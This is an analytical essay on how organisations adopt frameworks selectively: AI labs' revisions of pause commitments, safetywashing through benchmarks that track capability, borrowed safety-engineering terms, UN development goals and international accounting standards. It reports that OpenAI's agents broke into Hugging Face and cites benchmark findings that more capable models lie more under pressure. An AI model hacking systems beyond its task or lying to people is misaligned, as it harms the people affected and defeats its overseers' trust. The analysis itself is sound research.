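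Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to make a decision of this sort about its model Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Finding that the model could do so would not have forced a pause, because the company already had ASL-3 safeguards and would only have had to write a case about the risks of misalignment. But the next threshold for AI research required security against governments, which Anthropic might not have been able to provide.

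The pressure arises because the same company runs the test and faces the consequences of failing it. Anthropic responded by making those consequences less severe. It could instead have let an outside organization decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and by October 2026 it trusted one, METR, with employee-like access.

Anthropic's promise to pause can't guarantee a pause, because the company can rewrite it. The promise can still make it harder for Anthropic to skip a pause, since the company must announce the change and defend it. While the promise stood, it also affected what Anthropic built. The company credits the policy with pushing it to develop the filters that ASL-3 required.

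Withdrawing such a promise harms others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future coordination harder among developers and with governments. This matters for Anthropic's own plan, which depends on developers being able to trust one another's safety claims.

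Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, the company promises to "strongly consider pausing" even where neither of its two promises to delay applies. This adds no duty, because the company was always free to pause. A more substantial revision in April gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

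The July version also affects the two promises themselves. Anthropic would no longer count a model as highly capable just because AI had made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. If other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant, the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That aim is coherent, but the change still narrows the conditions under which the company must delay.

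### OpenAI, Google and the July 2026 index

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system. The clause resembles Anthropic's 2025 footnote.

In February 2025, Google dropped a different kind of promise, a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. That pledge ruled out those uses regardless of safeguards, so the argument about pausing unilaterally does not apply to it in the same way. A company can turn down a weapons contract without stopping its research. Rivals may take the contract, but refusing it would hurt the company much less than halting training would.

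In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

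The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Its panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Mistral objected that the approach penalises developers who release their weights and leave customers to build in their own controls. These are reasons for caution about the grades, which depend on what the reviewers value. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic's texts support the finding.

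The index covers much more than pausing, so Anthropic could rank first even after weakening its promise to pause. The company also had more to withdraw than developers that had never made a clear promise.

### Pausing without a promise

Soon after the index appeared, developers began to pause anyway. In August and September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training, and OpenAI shelved a planned release. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to build better protections against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

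These decisions are evidence against the most cynical view of the rewrite, that a company without a binding promise will never accept a delay. They also weaken part of Anthropic's own case, because the company evidently thought it could hold back a model for six weeks without losing its influence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. This counts against Hermle and Leicht's theory, but only weakly, because one day's trading over a short delay is little indication of how investors would react to a long one.

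The pauses do not show that the promise was unnecessary. The summer pauses came after AI agents had attacked a real company, whereas the 2023 policy aimed to stop training before a model became dangerous. The companies also chose what to pause and when to resume. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the November decision as covering the general release of new advanced models. The original promise also covered training, because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a model can cause harm while only its developer is using it.

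The public record is also skewed, because outsiders see the pauses that companies announce but not the cases where a company considered pausing and decided against it. A promise to pause at stated thresholds would help reveal those cases if someone independent could check the test results.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary measures, and Amodei seems to accept that goodwill is not enough. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Developers were sometimes willing in 2026, but under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic can decide against the next pause as long as it explains the decision in a Risk Report.

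## Safety benchmarks and safety terms used for other ends

A company can adopt a safety measure in full and still use it mainly for another purpose, such as marketing a more capable model. This is instrumental appropriation. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far AI safety benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score models for safety, can be used this way. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable in general, a developer can train a larger model and present its better score as progress on safety, even if it did no safety work. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they studied had this weakness.

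### Comparing safety scores with capability

The study covered 26 chat models with publicly available weights. The method has three steps.

1. Score every model on twelve ordinary capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Rescale the results so that each benchmark has the same average and spread.
2. Combine the twelve results into one capability score with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Here this single number captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks.
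3. Rank the models by capability and again by their score on a safety benchmark, with the scale arranged so that higher always means safer. Then calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no consistent relation.

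Suppose five models take two safety tests. One checks whether they repeat common misconceptions, and the other whether they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Misconceptions score (rank) | d² | Jailbreak score (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 (1) | 71 (2) | 1 | 55 (4) | 9 |
| B | 2.5 (2) | 74 (1) | 1 | 80 (1) | 1 |
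| C | 1.0 (3) | 60 (3) | 0 | 48 (5) | 4 |
| D | −1.5 (4) | 52 (4) | 0 | 75 (2) | 4 |
| E | −6.0 (5) | 40 (5) | 0 | 62 (3) | 4 |

For the misconceptions test, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For the jailbreak test, they add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. The developer of model D could expect a better misconceptions score simply by building a more capable model, but has no reason to expect the same on jailbreaks. These figures are fragile because, with five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking can change ρ by as much as 0.4.

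### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues express the correlations as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that scores on the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks in the study correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
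|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
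| Not just echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

QuALITY and GPQA are listed as safety benchmarks because researchers had used them to study scalable oversight, the supervision of models that know more than their supervisors. The negative figures mean that more capable models scored lower. WMDP scores therefore track capability very closely, but a developer can't use them to present a more capable model as safer.

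The result can also depend on how researchers calculate the score. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. On a general-knowledge test, a common measure of calibration called the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, which becomes very small when a model gets nearly everything right. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, even if its calibration does not improve.

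Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's use of the BBQ benchmark as an example of benchmark misuse. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. A second set of questions supplies the missing information, so it mostly tests reading comprehension, and BBQ's creators included it only for comparison. Scores on this second set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

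Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, and they may be right. They suggest that safetywashing arises in three ways: people count whatever safety teams produce as safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. All three are plausible, but the correlations don't test any of them.

### Properties that improve with capability

The main objection to this approach is that a property can matter for safety even if it improves as models become more capable. A medical chatbot that makes fewer false statements will harm fewer patients, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents.

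Their answer is mostly about where researchers should spend their time. If developers will fix a problem anyway by building more capable models, safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that will remain or get worse. They add that capability brings new dangers. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions may know more about making weapons, so a better truthfulness score doesn't mean overall risk has fallen.

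This is a good reason for a funder to prefer research on jailbreaks to research on misconceptions. It is less useful for judging what a company says about its product. A developer that reports fewer false answers from its new model may be telling the truth, and its customers benefit. But the developer misleads people if it presents the result as evidence of special effort on safety or of lower overall risk.

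A high correlation also doesn't prove that capability alone produced the better scores, since the companies that build the largest models may also spend the most on safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which had not yet gone through the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 69.7%, so safety training during fine-tuning can't explain most of the link.

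### Later tests of the finding

TruthfulQA can't distinguish an honest model from one that knows a lot. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers first gave a model a task that pressured it to make a false statement about a fact. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believed, and counted a lie if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

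This supports the 2024 study's criticism of truthfulness benchmarks, but it isn't independent confirmation, because much of the same team did the work at the same organisation, the Center for AI Safety. The scoring may also exaggerate the negative link, because a model lost no points for evading the question or having no consistent belief. A weak model with few settled beliefs therefore had fewer opportunities to lie.

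*Lies We Can See* (2026) reports high MASK scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so more capable models don't have to be less honest. It also compares MASK scores with how often models won as impostors in a game of deception, and finds no statistically significant relation. This check was exploratory, but it suggests that a benchmark can be distinct from capability and still be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

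An exploratory preprint on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, follows up the 2024 study more closely. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and used GPQA to measure capability, as the 2024 study implied they should.

In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, correlated at only 0.16. Another defect of the headline score is that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored.

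Their work also shows how small samples can mislead. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 with the first nine models but only 0.16 with 20. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64 with seven models) disappeared with 18 models (0.02). The 2024 study used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but eight were versions of Qwen 1.5, so its figures for individual benchmarks may not hold for today's models.

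The later evidence does support the broader claim that safety is partly separate from capability. Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers could have similar capability scores but different safety scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes improvements in safety and capability as "only partially correlated". It adds that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than greater capability alone would predict. Developers can therefore improve safety beyond what a larger model would achieve, and a benchmark that tracks capability captures little of that extra improvement.

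The meaning of "safety washing" has widened. *Safety Washing*, which proposes an index for auditing language models, applies the term to any systematic overestimate of safety by current evaluations. A developer can therefore be accused of it without having misrepresented anything, which makes the accusation easier to prove but much less serious.

### Words taken from safety engineering

Companies can appropriate safety terms as well as measurements. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they take established terms from safety engineering and give them vaguer, less demanding definitions. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry. They are most worried about military systems. An official who reads that a model has a "safety case" may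 approve the model on the assumption that it meets the standards the term normally implies.

An international engineering standard defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable before anyone can call a system safe. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should calculate the risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now both calculate the risks and decide which ones to accept.

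The contrast with the nuclear industry is less clear than they suggest. Starr worked on commercialising nuclear power, so he also had an interest in where the limit was set. But he stated the limit as a number that others could dispute and regulators could enforce.

### What a safety case used to require

A traditional safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Regulators often rely on safety cases when deciding whether to approve a system.

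In a hypothetical chemical plant, the tolerable risk might imply that an emergency shut-off valve can fail at most once in every 100 times workers need it. Engineers list the ways it could fail, work out how faults might combine, and test the valve and its backup. They then use the results to argue that the failure rate stays within the limit. An assessor can reject their argument if it overlooks a type of failure or rests on too few tests. Industry has a scale for such limits. A system at the second level may fail 0.1% to 1% of the times it is needed, and a system at the fourth and strictest level may fail 0.001% to 0.01% of the time.

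Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with Google DeepMind's framework, which refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". In their view, this reverses the proper order, in which the target comes from a decision about tolerable risk and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. If the developer derives the target from its own safety case, nobody outside the company has decided how safe the system needs to be.

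This criticism may be slightly harsh, because engineers also set targets for individual parts by analyzing the whole system. The valve's limit of one failure in 100 was set this way, but the analysis started from a tolerable risk for the plant. Khlaaf and Myers West find no equivalent starting point in the AI frameworks.

Some developers use another version, the "affirmative case", to argue that a model will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that developers give no probability for these claims and do not define "undermine" or "catastrophe". An assessor would struggle to say what evidence could disprove such a claim.

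The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff notice and how they respond. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful output from a model, as they did in the White House commitments. This is useful, but it doesn't test the organisation's ability to detect an attack. Khlaaf and Myers West think stress testing is the closer engineering equivalent.

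Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that the AI industry's use of the word "safety" has separated it from its practical engineering meaning and made it easier for politicians to dismiss. JD Vance, the US vice-president, has claimed in a speech that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future, but that building things such as "reliable power plants" will. Safety engineering is a large part of what makes a power plant reliable. One speech is weak evidence, though, since politicians complained about safety rules long before chatbots existed.

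### Adapting old tools to a new field

Developers can reply that a new field has to adapt the tools it inherits. Khlaaf and Myers West partly agree, noting that engineers regularly adapt their methods to new technologies and that systematic safety thinking can improve tests of what AI models can do.

The reply is partly convincing because a valve has one job in one place, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, some of them malicious. As with the Seoul frameworks, developers lack the accident records they would need to estimate failure rates. If regulators insisted on the traditional form, developers might stop writing structured arguments. Even an imperfect argument has some value if outsiders can examine it, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

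The list of hazards also needs to grow as circumstances change. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West treated harm from models' own autonomous actions as speculative, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A traditional safety case for a similar system would now have to cover that kind of behaviour.

However, the need to adapt is a stronger reason to change the method than to drop the limit on tolerable risk or let the developer alone choose it. Developers could also stay closer to the original by writing a separate case for each important use. Aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs, and Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no standard assessment exists for vehicles in general. Engineers already have a broader term, "assurance case", for structured arguments about goals other than safety. A developer that wanted only the method could use that term, but would lose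 the reassurance that the words "safety case" give customers and officials.

### Safety techniques as arguments against regulation

Companies can use AI safety techniques to influence the law. Yew and Judge (2025) analyse this in *Anti-Regulatory AI* using a distinction from Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks. A company can reduce the burden of the law by avoiding it, arranging its activities so that existing rules don't apply or are hard to enforce, or by trying to change it, traditionally through lobbying.

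End-to-end encryption is an example of avoidance. Meta presented it on Facebook Messenger as a protection for users' privacy and safety. It can give users real protection, but it also prevents Meta from reading their messages, which can reduce the company's legal costs and save it the expense of moderating the messages or handing them over to the authorities.

Yew and Judge discuss open model releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques as ways of changing the law. In 2024, when California was considering the AI safety bill SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of evaluation science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had called evaluation practices "nascent" and suggested that governments focus on helping them mature. Google told the EU that privacy-enhancing technologies deserved priority, and that using them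 would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's data requirements.

Yew and Judge think such arguments direct attention away from legal duties and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They don't claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone. The point about immaturity was at least partly correct, since Anthropic later found its own thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, and a legislature can't correct a badly designed test as quickly as a company can.

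But in 2024 Anthropic was already relying on evaluations to decide whether to pause its own training. If the tests were good enough for that decision, they were good enough for some legal duty, such as publishing the results. Amodei did not rule this out, because he objected only to legislation that was too prescriptive or too early. The argument is more suspect if a company never explains what would make evaluations mature enough, since it can then raise the same objection to every new bill.

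### What documents can show about motive

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is the broadest study of how companies write about safety. It covers 75 safety-related documents from three major chatbot developers. Its method, critical discourse analysis, involves close reading for how a text distributes power and responsibility, including through what it leaves out.

In these documents, companies, users and governments share responsibility for safety, but it is unclear who is accountable for a failure. The companies describe governance mainly in terms of internal committees and call for regulation selectively. They present risks as wide-ranging and urgent, and propose to manage them through constant monitoring, red-teaming and gradual release. De and colleagues conclude that this language portrays the companies as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

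The emphasis on gradual release is especially convenient for a developer. If releasing a model and learning from what happens is part of the safety method, selling a product counts as safety work. Gradual release may also be sound practice, since some faults appear only when many people use a system. A company could publish the same page whether it sincerely believed this or only wanted the sales.

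A reader can use a company's public documents to show that it changed a definition, left out a risk it had previously acknowledged, or praised its evaluations to customers while telling legislators that the science was too young. Interpreting these documents is less certain. De and colleagues see blurred accountability, but another reader might see an accurate description, because users and governments do affect how safe a model is in practice. Companies also write public documents to reassure people, so the documents reveal little about arguments inside the company.

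Yew and Judge address this problem by distinguishing three charges. Framing means drawing attention to some effects of a technology and away from others. Washing means exaggerating or concealing its effects, and a pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. A critic can demonstrate framing from the text alone. Proving washing requires evidence of what the technology does, and proving a pretext requires evidence of what the company wanted. Khlaaf and Myers West likewise allow that developers may weaken safety principles "purposely or inadvertently".

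Better evidence of motive would come from internal messages, testimony from employees, or a company's behaviour once a safety measure stops being useful to it. If a developer advertises its score on a benchmark for several years, then drops the benchmark without explanation as soon as a new model does worse, it was probably using the score mainly for publicity. That motive is much less likely if the developer keeps publishing the falling score.

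## Two frameworks meant to be taken whole: the Sustainable Development Goals and international accounting standards

Some frameworks contain a clause meant to prevent selective adoption. The mildest version is a declaration of indivisibility, which says that a framework's parts belong together but sets no consequence for adopting only some of them. The member states of the United Nations declared their 17 Sustainable Development Goals indivisible in 2015, but governments have continued to choose among them. A rule against partial adoption is stricter because it attaches a consequence, such as losing the right to claim to follow the framework. International accounting standards gained such a rule in 1997, after companies had spent years claiming to follow the standards "except" for the ones they disliked. Companies still broke standards they claimed to follow, but they complied more closely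 when they also had to answer to American regulators.

### Seventeen goals and room to choose

The Sustainable Development Goals run to 2030 and cover subjects from hunger to ocean life, divided into 169 specific targets. Governments adopted them without a vote on 25 September 2015 in the UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015), which calls them "integrated and indivisible". The phrase had a practical purpose, since a country that burns more coal to create jobs may make progress on growth while losing ground on climate and health. A government that reports only on growth can hide that loss.

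The resolution also gave governments wide discretion. They repeated that the goals were indivisible, but in the same sentence agreed to respect "national policies and priorities". Each government sets its own national targets, and reporting is voluntary. A government that chooses to report writes a Voluntary National Review and presents it at the UN's annual High-level Political Forum. The forum cannot reject a review or stop a government from claiming to pursue the goals.

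The goals can also conflict. The economic growth in goal 8 may be incompatible with some of the environmental targets, and calling the set indivisible doesn't settle which target should give way. Any government with a limited budget has to put some goals first, and the declaration has no test for distinguishing sensible priorities from cherry-picking.

### What governments put first

Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, analysed the national reviews of 19 countries at different income levels. Goal 1, on poverty, and goal 8, on growth and jobs, were by far the most widely prioritised. Forestier and Kim also looked closely at Bhutan and Vietnam to find out why. GLOBALGOALS, the research project behind the study, reports in its summary, *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020), that the priorities in both countries matched objectives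 senior politicians had long held. International organisations had more influence later, when they decided which projects to fund.

A poor country that concentrates on poverty is tailoring the goals to its needs. But GLOBALGOALS reports that countries favoured the same two goals whatever their income, which is harder to explain by local need. Local need could still be the reason, since rich countries have poverty by their own definitions and every government worries about jobs. The study is also small, and it measures what governments wrote about their priorities, which may differ from how they spent their money.

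Mentioning a goal takes little effort, and most governments mention nearly all of them. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* counts how many of 45 national reviews addressed each goal.

| Goal | Reviews that addressed it, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Health; education; gender equality; peace and justice | 44 each |
| Growth and jobs | 43 |
| Poverty | 42 |
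| Climate; life on land | 39 each |
| Responsible consumption and production | 37 |
| Ocean life | 33 |

Across all 17 goals, the average coverage was 91%. The low figure for ocean life probably reflects tailoring in many cases, since the countries reporting that year included Austria, Nepal and Zambia, which have no coast. Being landlocked doesn't justify omitting climate or consumption, however. The committee found a similar weakness among the 41 countries that reported in 2021, when ocean life and life on land were again among the least reported goals. Its *2021 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* also lists cities among them.

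The evidence on whether governments neglect the environment as a whole is mixed. GLOBALGOALS's *Prioritisation of SDGs* reports that Forestier's thesis, on which the article drew, found no overt preference for economic, social or environmental goals. Broader research has found that both rich and poor countries tend to put social and economic goals ahead of environmental ones.

The reviews look much more selective in their details. Governments published 195 reviews in English, French or Spanish between 2016 and 2020. On average, these reviews gave figures for only 28.7% of the 60 official indicators related to health, although UN guidelines asked countries to review all the indicators. The average was 49.2% for indicators on the health of newborns and children but less than a fifth for those on health systems and universal health coverage. The overall average rose from 22.3% in the first three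 years to 37.5% in the last two.

Some of these gaps exist because governments don't collect the data. But high-income countries, which can best afford statisticians, also did poorly at reporting their progress. A government that reports on child deaths and leaves out access to health care can still say, correctly, that it has addressed the health goal. A reader who checks only the 17 headings would miss the omission.

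### More change in language than in budgets

By April 2021, researchers had published more than 3,000 studies of the goals, and most of the political effects they had found were changes in how people talked. Governments cited the goals in policy documents, and 176 countries had presented reviews. Some governments also changed how they were organised. The Netherlands, for example, set up a body to coordinate policy, and Germany promoted exchanges between ministries.

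There was little evidence that the goals had led governments to reallocate substantial amounts of money or pass stricter laws. Governments tended to carry out the goals that supported their existing policies. Paraguay's national development plan for 2030 dates from 2014, a year before the goals existed, and the government never merged the two. Four years after the goals were set, South Africa adopted an energy plan under which coal would still supply 59% of its electricity in 2030.

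In many of the studies, researchers assumed that the goals caused any change in line with them after 2015. That assumption would exaggerate the goals' effect, yet researchers still found only a small one. The studies also contain less evidence about the poorest countries and about local government, although cities were often more ambitious than national governments.

None of this isolates the effect of the words "integrated and indivisible", because no comparison group of countries received the same goals without them. Governments might have been even more selective if they had adopted 17 separate goals, and campaigners do use the full set to challenge governments on what they have neglected. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the declaration didn't stop governments from favouring the goals they already liked.

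Later work has focused on what a review should examine. *Accelerating Progress on SDGs Requires Greater Analysis of Countries' SDG Implementation Policies* (Elder, 2025) suggests that weak national policies and budgets could be an important reason why the goals are off track. It calls for the reviews to assess both, which would make it harder for governments to satisfy them with words alone. UN DESA's *2025 VNR Synthesis Report* (2025) is more positive about the existing process, and describes greater reliance on evidence and better coordination among the 35 countries that reported that year. A country can make these improvements in planning and reporting while still spending its money on the same few goals.

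Companies have adopted the goals too, and critics have accused some of "SDG-washing", using the language of the goals to disguise business as usual. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Urbieta and Boiral (2022), in *Organizations' engagement with sustainable development goals*, noted that the goals had attracted great media interest and high expectations, but little empirical work on how committed organisations were to them. Selectivity is harder to judge in a company than in a government. A software firm that reports on education but not ocean life may be reporting on the area where it has some influence, but it would be much harder to defend leaving out the electricity its data centres use.

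### The OECD's principles for AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made a weaker declaration of the same type in its 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, one of the main international texts on AI. The Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI, on inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations on national policy. The OECD describes the five principles as "complementary" and says they "should be considered as a whole". The OECD (2024) kept that clause when it revised the text in May 2024.

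"Considered" is a weaker requirement than "adopted". An official can consider all five principles, decide that growth matters most, and act on that one. The clause also doesn't cover the recommendations on national policy, which are in a separate section. OECD recommendations aren't legally binding, and a country that neglects some of the principles can still call itself an adherent.

There is no good evidence on whether the clause has changed anything. Since 2019, governments have written AI strategies and laws that resemble the principles, but they had other reasons to do so, including pressure from voters and each other's example. To show that the clause had an effect, a researcher would need to find governments that had planned to leave out a principle and put it back because of the clause. The experience with the UN goals is a reason to expect few such cases.

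### Accounting standards with exceptions

International accounting standards had a similar problem in the 1990s. The International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), a private body founded by the accounting profession in 1973, wrote standards that investors could use to compare companies across borders. Such comparisons were otherwise difficult because two companies in the same business could present their accounts quite differently in different markets (IR Impact, *Standard practice*, 2000). But the committee could not make anyone use its standards. After more than 25 years of work on harmonisation, national legislators and the bodies they had authorised still set accounting rules (Gebhardt, *The Evolution of Global Standards of Accounting*, 2000).

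Companies that wanted foreign investors adopted the standards voluntarily, and some adopted them only in part, which critics called "IAS lite". For example, a company would state that its accounts complied with international standards except for the treatment of goodwill, where it kept its old method.

Goodwill shows how much an exception could raise a company's reported profits. Suppose a company pays 100 million euros for a rival whose assets, after debts, are worth 60 million. The other 40 million is goodwill, the amount paid for things like reputation and loyal customers. Under the international standard at the time, the company had to spread that cost over no more than 20 years, which would reduce its reported profits by at least 2 million a year. Spreading it over 40 years would reduce them by only 1 million a year. Charging it all directly to reserves, a part of shareholders' funds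 on the balance sheet, would never reduce reported profits.

An investor who read the notes could adjust for an exception that the company had disclosed. Some companies, however, claimed compliance and broke the standards anyway. Street, Gray and Bryant (1999), in *Acceptance and observance of international accounting standards*, examined the 1996 accounts of major companies from around the world that claimed to comply. The standards they checked had recently gone through a revision intended to make accounts more comparable. They found significant non-compliance, including companies that:

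- charged goodwill to reserves or spread it over more than 20 years;
- kept gains or losses out of reported profit, or used too loose a definition of "extraordinary" items;
- left out required information about pensions, or about property and equipment that they had revalued;
- failed to adjust the accounts of subsidiaries in countries with hyperinflation;
- failed to record certain development costs as assets;
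- valued inventories by a method that the standard did not allow.

Several of these breaches could make a company look more profitable or hide something awkward. The breach on development costs usually lowers reported profit, because a company that doesn't record the costs as an asset has to deduct them immediately. So not all the breaches were attempts to make results look better. Some companies may just have kept using methods that national rules had often allowed. That would still be selective adoption, since they claimed to follow the international standards, but it is weaker evidence of cherry-picking.

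### The rule in IAS 1

The IASC had a strong reason to act, because it wanted the world's securities regulators, through their association IOSCO, to accept its standards for companies listing shares abroad. Regulators were unlikely to accept a label that companies could use without following the standards. The most important of these regulators was the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Zeff (1998), in *The Coming Confrontation on International Accounting Standards*, expected that in 1999 the SEC would begin a "momentous process" of judging the standards.

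In 1997 the committee revised IAS 1, its standard on how to present accounts. A company could no longer describe its accounts as complying with international standards unless they met every requirement of each applicable standard and official interpretation. The change took effect with accounts for 1999.

The rule allows some flexibility. It covers only "applicable" standards, so a company with no subsidiary in a country with hyperinflation can ignore the standard on hyperinflation. Companies also don't have to apply the standards to amounts too small to matter to investors. In extremely rare cases where following a requirement would mislead readers, a company may depart from it if it explains the departure and gives the financial effect. A company can't use any of these provisions just because a standard is expensive to follow or lowers its profits.

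The IASC restricted only the claim of compliance. If national law allowed it, a company could still publish accounts that followed most of the standards and list the differences, but it could no longer say that the accounts complied. This made the rule practical for a private body with no power over companies' accounts, and investors could still use the information in partly compliant accounts.

In 2001, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) replaced the committee that wrote the rule and called its new standards International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). It kept the ban on claiming partial compliance and added that companies that do comply must say so in an "explicit and unreserved statement". A new standard, IFRS 18, replaces IAS 1 for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and the board has moved the rule on claims to IAS 8 without changing its substance.

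### What auditors and regulators add

The IASC could write the rule but could not inspect a single company's accounts. Auditors and securities regulators do most of that work.

An auditor's report names the accounting framework the auditor used to judge the accounts. If the accounts seriously depart from that framework and the company won't correct them, the auditor must either qualify the opinion, approving the accounts except for the stated problem, or reject the accounts as a whole. Either result can alarm lenders and investors. The company pays its auditor, which is a weakness, but auditors can lose their licences or face lawsuits if they approve false claims. Nobody who assesses a company's adoption of an AI framework faces comparable penalties under the framework itself.

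A securities regulator can demand explanations, order a company to correct its accounts and, in serious cases, stop trading in its shares. The company can't choose a more lenient regulator without leaving that market.

Evidence from the period suggests that both made a difference. Street and Bryant, in *Disclosure Level and Compliance with IASs*, found that companies with U.S. listings or filings complied more closely with international standards. Compliance was also higher where the auditor stated that the accounts followed international accounting standards and that the audit followed international auditing standards. Street and Bryant considered compliance among companies without U.S. listings or filings to be "of great concern".

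Both correlations have another possible explanation. A company that expects to pass close inspection is more willing to list its shares in New York, and an auditor is more willing to endorse accounts that already comply. Responsible Care raised the same problem, since the companies that chose to join differed from those that did not. Neither compliance study followed the same companies from before the 1997 rule to after it, so neither can show how much the rule itself achieved.

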